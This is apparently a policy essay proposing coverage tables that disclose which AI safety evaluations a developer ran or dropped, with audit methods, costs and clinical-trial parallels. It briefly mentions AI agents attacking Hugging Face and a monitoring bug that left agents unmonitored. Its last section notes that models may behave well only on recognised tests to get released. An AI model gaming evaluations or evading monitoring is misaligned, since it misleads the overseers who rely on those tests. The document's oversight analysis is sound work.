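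Somebody could delete a log, so the assessor also needs the compute records, which list the jobs that used the company's processors. If a job ran the release model through evaluation software for six hours and left no log, the assessor should ask why. Small benchmarks are harder to trace because they use little computing power. Brundage and colleagues warn that tracking compute is technically difficult and that less thorough audits will have to take a company's figures on trust. For studies with human participants, invoices and ethics applications are better evidence than logs or compute records.

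Logs and compute records cover only what somebody ran. They may also record that a run stopped after 60 questions without giving the reason.

An assessor can check every row of a table of ordinary length against the logs, but usually can't rerun every test. The assessor can rerun a random sample instead. Suppose a table has 30 rows, three of them false, and the assessor reruns ten. The chance of picking at least one false row is 1 − (20 × 19 × 18)/(30 × 29 × 28), or 72%. If only one row is false, the chance is 33%, so the assessor should also rerun the rows that mattered most to the release decision. Scores vary between runs, so both sides should agree beforehand how large a difference would count as a mismatch.

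### Asking about abandoned tests

Staff may remember tests that left no record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. They can test internal systems, read documents and question staff, and compare what they learn from each.

Charnock and colleagues focus on how companies use AI internally. They leave out pre-release tests of the finished model because an evaluator can usually run those remotely. But an assessor checking a coverage table needs access to the company's people and records to find out which tests it abandoned, so the embedded approach extends naturally to this work.

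The assessor should speak to the engineers and contractors who ran the tests, separately from the managers who wrote the report. The assessor should ask which tests they started but didn't finish, which they proposed but never got to run, and, if somebody told them to stop a test, what the scores were by then.

Staff won't always answer freely. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the most demanding audits include protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for coming forward.

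The hardest omission to detect is a test that two researchers discussed but never entered in the plan. It has no row in the table, no log or compute record, and perhaps no written trace. Meeting notes or an interview might reveal it, but if they don't, the assessor can report only that nobody mentioned such a test.

Two early embedded assessments give an idea of how long such checks take, although neither was about coverage. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found a bug that left some agents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within a day. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the attack that its agents had carried out on Hugging Face, but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to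 go through. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and still couldn't question the model involved.

The assessor should finish by recording how far they were able to check each row. "Score confirmed by rerun", "matches the log", "developer's word only" and "access refused" would cover most cases. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list everything the auditor excluded and why, such as a lack of resources or denied access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. In a coverage table, the assessor would then treat the row as unsupported.

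### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors could both say they had "audited" a table after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. They don't discuss coverage tables, so the two right-hand columns below show how the levels could apply to one. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor could check | What the auditor could miss |
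|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Whether the model shows dangerous abilities in the auditor's own tests; whether the table fits the documents supplied | A false row backed by a false document |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | A sample of rows, using logs, compute records, reruns and interviews | Errors in rows outside the sample; careful concealment |
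| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every row, with continuous access to records and decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Every row, even if the company is actively trying to deceive | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could be expected to catch a developer reporting only its favourable results. Auditors at that level also check that the model they test is the one customers use, by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. This check would confirm the table's "model tested" entry. At AAL-1, an auditor largely accepts what the company says, so a table that omits several dropped tests could pass.

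In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in it. They were much less sure about the two higher levels, which they expected in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if audits became common. The paper acknowledges that an auditor who hopes for more work from a company may soften its findings, and it calls for research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, is more cautious about outside assessments, describing them as a way to confirm developers' claims "where appropriate".

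### Who controls what the assessor publishes

An assessor may find a missing row and be unable to tell anyone. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers and assessors to agree on publication terms before the work begins. The developer could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The assessor would have the final say over everything else and would state whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits: a developer could remove security details or trade secrets, but not a finding because it was unfavourable.

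SecureBio already does something similar. It shows developers its reports in advance so they can point out confidential business information, but it does not let them hide poor results.

Developers have had more power in some other assessments. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, apart from an agreed description of the work and its terms. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because it didn't need the companies' approval to publish. The report opens by stating that METR's conclusions didn't depend on redacted information, except where noted. But METR didn't mark every place where it had removed supporting detail. Unmarked cuts would be a serious problem in a review of a coverage table, because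 readers couldn't tell whether the assessor had found nothing wrong with a row or had removed the criticism.

Assessors also change their minds, sometimes after hearing from the developer. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, it published both versions with an appendix on how they differ, so readers can see whether a criticism became milder.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but a bare statement that an assessment took place could give readers false confidence. Charnock and colleagues ultimately recommend detailed public reports that developers can't block. A developer that insists on an exit clause should disclose it beside the assessor's name in the coverage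 table, so that readers don't mistake the assessor's silence for approval.

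## What the table costs developers and gives readers

Based on Brundage and colleagues' rough figures, an outside audit of a coverage table could cost $300,000 or more. Writing the table should cost far less, but any figure is an estimate because developers don't yet publish tables in this format.

### Ten to thirty hours of staff time

Suppose a developer has planned 40 evaluations. For each finished test, somebody copies the version, size and model name from the run log and checks them, which might take 15 minutes. A dropped test might take perhaps 45 minutes, because somebody has to find out who stopped it and when, write the reason, and agree with colleagues on how the gap affects the safety conclusion. Not counting legal review, the whole table would take 10 hours if every test was finished, 30 hours if every test was dropped, and 15 hours if 30 were finished and ten were dropped. These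 times are illustrative guesses.

A project in medicine recorded how long similar work took. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 clinical trials to see whether the researchers had reported every outcome they planned to measure, such as deaths or blood pressure. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. The trials had about 14 planned outcomes on average, so the checkers spent very roughly 4 to 31 minutes per outcome. At that rate, a 40-row table would take 3 to 20 hours. A developer with a dated list of planned evaluations would save the time the checkers spent finding the original plans, but would need extra time to explain any gaps, which the checkers didn't have to do.

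The US government has estimated how much time a reporting duty much broader than a coverage table would take. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed this duty in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposed rule covers development work and cybersecurity measures as well as red-teaming results, according to *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The trade association SIIA (2024) reports the government's estimate as 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours a year for each, or 83 hours per quarterly report.

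Another trade association, CCIA (2024), replied that this figure "vastly underestimates" the work. Both associations speak for companies that would have to file the reports, so they have a reason to call the burden high, but people who have never filled in a form do tend to underestimate how long it takes. If the estimate for a coverage table is too low by a factor of three, the table would take 30 to 90 hours.

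McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that safety teams wouldn't need significantly more effort than a rigorous evaluation already takes. When they wrote example answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They hope their template might even save developers time, but they give no measured hours.

A coverage table can achieve the same aim if the developer dated its plan and kept its logs. If the developer has to work out in June, from old messages, which tests it meant to run in March, a single row could take hours.

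The timing of the work also matters. Thirty hours spread over ten test leads and three months is hardly noticeable, but in the last week before a release, the same work would take up most of one safety researcher's time, probably when the team can least spare it.

### Costs that no timesheet records

Openness can make a careful developer look worse than a secretive one. Larch's table lists gaps in seven of its 12 tests. A competitor could run the other five tests in full, publish only those, and show no gaps.

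Critics can also use the details that companies publish. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers often fail to bring out their models' full abilities. For example, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman says his examples are cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. A company that publishes more will probably supply more of the examples, at least until its competitors have to publish too.

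The legal exposure is harder to judge and will vary from country to country. If someone uses Larch to attack a company's network, the victim's lawyers could point to the row where the developer admitted it "can't rule out attacks without human help". Leaving the row out protects the developer less than it seems to, because a court could order it to hand over internal messages that might show the same thing. But a public row makes it easier for lawyers to decide that a case is worth bringing. Falsely marking an evaluation as "run" is riskier still, because anyone with access to the logs can disprove the claim.

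Lawyers may respond by making every reason vaguer. For example, they might replace "The release committee decided on 28 May not to wait" with "resource constraints". That would reduce the legal risk but remove most of the information readers could use, so the developer should decide before testing who has final say over the wording.

Even a simple form can cause delay. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, studied what happened when the journal PLOS ONE asked researchers submitting animal studies to complete a reporting checklist. The median time that papers spent in the editorial office rose from six days to nine. These figures include time spent waiting for authors. Much of the delay from a coverage table would probably also be spent waiting, for a manager's approval or a lawyer's comments. Three days is a small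 delay for a journal article, but it may feel like a large one to a company trying to release a model before a rival does.

Finally, competitors can learn from the table which tests the developer takes seriously and how many attempts it gives a model. The shortened rows described earlier can keep dangerous details from attackers, but they do little to keep this information from competitors. The developer can leave out its test questions and prompting methods, since none of the seven columns requires them.

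### What each reader gains

A regulator could use the Larch table to decide which tests to run itself. If a government institute has time for only one cyber evaluation, it should choose the attack on a simulated network, which the developer tried once per network instead of five times. Without the table, the institute might repeat the short hacking challenges instead.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little. Stein-Perlman can imagine evaluations helping to inform governments but doesn't really see it happening. A coverage table alone wouldn't change that, because a regulator also needs staff who read it and the authority to ask for a missing test.

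Customers can compare the gaps in testing with their own plans, which they couldn't do from a statement that the model "passed our safety evaluations". A company that wants to give Larch access to its internal systems would learn that the developer has little evidence on attacks against whole networks. A charity that wants Larch to talk to people in distress would learn that there is no evidence on persuasion, and could run a small trial first or choose another model.

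Researchers can use the dropped rows as a list of work that still needs doing. A university with an approved persuasion study could offer to run it on Larch. Researchers could also compare tables from several developers to find tests that everyone has trouble finishing. If five developers drop the same laboratory study because of cost, one shared study might be a better use of money than five separate plans.

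The table gives the developer a record to use for its next model. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it considered its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic did not repeat this or mention its earlier statement in its next report, on Claude 4. The staff who wrote the second report may have had a good reason for the omission, or may not have known about the statement. If they had started a coverage table with the rows from the earlier report, they would have had to fill in the last column for LAB-Bench.

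These readers gain little if the tests were weak. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better prompting and tools, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. The table would still list all of these tests as "run" if the developer had planned them that way. A specialist who saw "one attempt each" in the size column might suspect the score was too low, but most customers wouldn't.

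### What happened when heart researchers had to declare their plans

Medicine has decades of experience with dated plans. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviews 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had a plan registered in advance, but all 25 published later had one on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. Researchers who register there have to name a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment.

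| | Published before 2000, not registered in advance | Published from 2000, registered in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Treatment helped, judged by the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Treatment did harm | 1 | 1 |
| Report includes a diagram accounting for participants | 5 (17%) | 14 (56%) |

The researchers' other results suggest why the rate fell. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators could have chosen the main result afterwards, they could have claimed success in at least those 12 trials (48%), not far below the earlier 57%.

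Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Industry funding should have pushed results towards success. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Reporting standards also tightened at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the fall, and 55 trials were too few to show that it did.

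Larger samples show a smaller difference in the same direction. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) examined 322 trials from medical reviews and found that treatments tended to look more effective in trials that hadn't been registered in advance. The odds ratios in those trials, which measure the treatment's effect, were 0.81 times those in the other trials. A figure below 1 means a larger apparent benefit in the trials not registered in advance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so chance could explain the difference.

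Acupuncture is an exception. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* reports significant results in 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones, which is no real difference. Registration probably reduces selective reporting in many fields, but the fall from 57% to 8% is not a reliable guide to its effect elsewhere.

### Planned outcomes that disappeared anyway

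Registration let anyone who looked see which outcomes were missing. Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, the main reporting standard for clinical trials. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes as long as they say so and give reasons, and Goldacre's team counted every declared change as correct.

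Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and only 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these weren't in the plans. Goldacre and colleagues later learned of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they recorded, so careless checking can't account for the result.

They then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and two journals rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. A dated plan gives outsiders evidence for a complaint, but they still need someone willing to publish it.

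### A diagram much like a coverage table

CONSORT also includes a participant flow diagram, which is similar to a coverage table. It shows how many people the researchers assessed, how many they assigned to each treatment, how many received it, how many dropped out and how many they included in the analysis, with reasons for the losses. A reader can see at once, for example, that a trial began with 400 people and ended with 250.

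Researchers often leave parts of participant flow diagrams blank. Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials*, found a diagram in 263 of 469 trial reports from 2009. Diagrams appeared in 62% of reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT and 29% of reports in other journals. Only 18 of the 236 diagrams that the team examined in detail were complete. Nearly all gave the number of people who entered the trial, but just 40% gave reasons for dropouts.

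Later work found much the same weakness. *Reporting of flow diagrams in randomised controlled trials*, a survey of dental research, rated 56% of 317 diagrams complete and found that 30% lacked the reasons for losses. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs* found that researchers publishing in six major journals described what happened after people joined a trial far better than what happened before. Surveys define "complete" differently, so the percentages don't show a trend. The findings do suggest that developers would neglect a coverage table's column for reasons and its rows for tests that never started.

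Hopewell and colleagues also measured how much a good diagram helps readers, by searching the full text of 54 reports with incomplete diagrams for the missing items. The search took a median of six minutes per report. A typical diagram lacked seven of 17 items, and four were still missing or unclear after the search.

If a coverage table saved each reader only six minutes, 300 people would have to read it to offset 30 hours of staff time. That is a modest number for a widely used model. The larger benefit is that a table can give readers information they couldn't find by searching. Hopewell and colleagues searched for four items without finding them, and more time wouldn't have helped.

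Trials with good participant flow diagrams tend to be better reported in general. *Adherence to participant flow diagrams in trials on postoperative pain management* covers 570 trials, and the 240 with adequate diagrams also had better explanations of their exclusions and statistics. Careful researchers may do both well, so this doesn't prove that drawing the diagram made anyone more careful.

Hair and colleagues tested this by randomly dividing papers submitted to PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete the checklist, saying where in the paper they had covered each item. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. None of the 672 accepted papers met the whole standard. Only one of the 38 items clearly improved. Compliance with the item on describing how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%.

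They contrast this with a group of *Nature* journals, where a compulsory checklist at the revision stage improved reporting. They suspect that requests without checks achieve little, and recommend shorter lists of the most important items.

### How much of this applies to AI testing

Experience in medicine shows that somebody other than the author has to compare the plan with the report. Goldacre's team and Hair's team both found poor reporting among people who had formally accepted a standard. A developer could fill in every cell of a coverage table and still mislead readers if nobody checks the rows against the logs.

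Medical researchers also often register their plans late. From July 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Of the 133 trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample that began after that date, only 69 (52%) were registered on time, even though researchers who registered late risked having their papers rejected. AI developers publish their own model reports, so no editor can reject them.

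A drug researcher hopes for a large effect, while an AI developer about to release a model hopes for low scores on dangerous abilities. Either could run many tests and report only the results they hoped for.

Clinical trials differ from AI evaluations in ways that limit the comparison. A drug stays the same during the years a trial takes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that CONSORT and its companion standard for trial plans assume a fixed treatment and established regulators, whereas developers change AI models quickly. The entry "run on an earlier model" is common in AI testing but would be strange in a drug trial. A benchmark also costs much less to repeat than a trial.

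Safety conclusions usually rest on a dozen or more tests, with none named by the developer as primary. Kaplan and Irvin's figures suggest that naming one in advance matters a lot. Developers could do this by marking, in the dated plan, the few rows that the release decision will depend on. A gap in one of those rows would then be hard to describe later as minor.

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* quotes the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done." It also says that trial reporting is still inadequate, nearly thirty years after the standard's first version. AI developers would be starting with less developed reporting practices, and a first coverage table will probably be incomplete. Readers would therefore have reason to check it, but the likely gaps are a weak reason to wait for a better format.

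### Planning fewer tests to look complete

A developer that knows readers will count its gaps can plan fewer tests. This is the most serious objection to the coverage table, because if the table discouraged developers from attempting difficult tests, everyone would know less than before. Long studies with human participants would be most at risk.

Suppose the developer of Larch is preparing a successor. The developer had trouble with seven of its 12 tests last time, so it now plans only eight, all easy to finish, and reports that it ran eight of eight.

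A minimum list, compiled from the previous report and the safety framework as described earlier, would expose this, so planning fewer tests would no longer make the table look better. If the eight tests all come from the old list, and the framework has one danger level that none of the old tests covered, the table would need 13 rows. Eight would be marked "run" and five "dropped", with a reason for each, and the share of completed tests would fall from 100% to 62%.

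The reply fails in several situations. The developer writes its own safety framework, so it can remove a danger level before drawing up the list. One report later, comparing the last two versions of the framework will no longer show the change. A company releasing its first model has no previous report, and its framework may be very short. The list also sets no minimum difficulty for a test, so one easy quiz about computer security could fill the row for a danger level that should be tested with a week of attempted attacks.

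Worse, the minimum list could discourage new tests, because a cautious manager may avoid trying an experimental test if every test tried becomes a permanent row. A partial remedy is to list a retired test as "dropped" in one report, with the reason and its last score, and then remove it. A test the developer skipped for lack of time should stay on the list, because the danger it was meant to measure hasn't gone away.

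The evidence from medicine is only mildly reassuring. The plans for the trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked listed an average of 12 secondary outcomes, even though any of them could later count as missing. Researchers evidently hadn't cut their lists to a minimum, but they had little reason to, because hardly anyone was checking at the time.

Readers can help by not penalizing developers for reporting gaps. If journalists and customers treat a table that discloses seven gaps as worse than a report with no table, developers will learn to plan fewer evaluations or publish nothing. A regulator could remove much of the problem by setting the minimum list of evaluations itself, though it would have to update the list as models improve.

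### Tying the table to a release

Publishing a coverage table at a model's release has serious drawbacks, though it seems the natural time because developers already publish model reports then. When a task can hold up a launch, staff come under pressure to finish it somehow. Safety researchers might spend their last days before a release polishing explanations when they should be looking at the results.

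Tying the table to the release date also wrongly suggests that the danger begins at release. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before customers do. During that time, thieves could steal the model, or it could misbehave while working inside the company. A table published only at release would be too late for these risks, and an unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2 would never get one.

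A developer can split the work by first publishing the list of planned tests on release day, with a status and a model name for each. This might take an hour or two for 40 rows if the developer has kept its logs in order. Within a month, when the team has time to write them properly, it publishes the reasons tests were cut short or dropped and the effects on the safety conclusion. For models used only inside the company, the developer publishes a table every quarter.

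The short list is worth insisting on at release. People used Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than a month before Google published detailed safety results, and a rule that allowed a month for everything would have permitted most of that delay. Splitting the table would still make customers wait for the last column, which shows how much a gap matters.

CCIA asked the American government to replace quarterly reports with reports every six or twelve months, arguing that quarterly ones would burden both the companies and the officials who had to read them. But even quarterly tables can leave readers with old results. If staff start using a new model just after a table comes out, outsiders could have only the previous model's results to rely on for three months. That is reasonable if models improve slowly and the previous one was far below the danger levels. If AI systems come to do much of the research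 themselves and progress speeds up, three months could be far too long.

### Training a model until it passes

A developer can run every planned test on the release model, mark every row "run", report a reassuring score for each, and still release a dangerous model. This can happen when the team uses the tests to guide training. The team tests a version, adjusts the training to fix any problem it finds, and repeats this until a version passes. The version it releases is bound to score well, because the team would have kept going otherwise.

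This weakens a test quickly. Suppose every version of a model has the same hidden fault, and a test catches it 80% of the time. If the results for different versions are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of versions tested.

| Versions tested | Chance that a faulty version passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

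Real versions of a model are similar to one another, so their results aren't independent and the true figures would be different. But training can also make a model's behaviour worse than the table indicates, because the model may learn to behave well in situations that look like the tests and badly elsewhere. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well to get released.

The problem is worst for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people, because developers train models to behave well. It is less severe for tests of dangerous knowledge or skill when the developer uses a variant without safeguards and reports the highest score from several snapshots, as Anthropic does for many of its evaluations. The developer is then reporting the most alarming result instead of waiting for a reassuring one.

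A full table can't show that a model is safe, but it can help readers judge how strong the evidence from a pass is. In the row for each test, the developer could state how many versions of the model it tested and whether it changed the training in response to the results. A pass marked "Run: tenth version tested, training changed after six failures" is much weaker evidence than one marked "Run: first and only use".

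That second entry is possible only if the developer holds some tests back until training is over, which is easiest if it has chosen them in its dated plan. This only partly solves the problem, because when a model fails a held-back test, the developer will try to fix the fault and test again. From then on, the developer is using that test to guide training, like any other. It can prepare several held-back tests for the same danger, but each failure uses one up.
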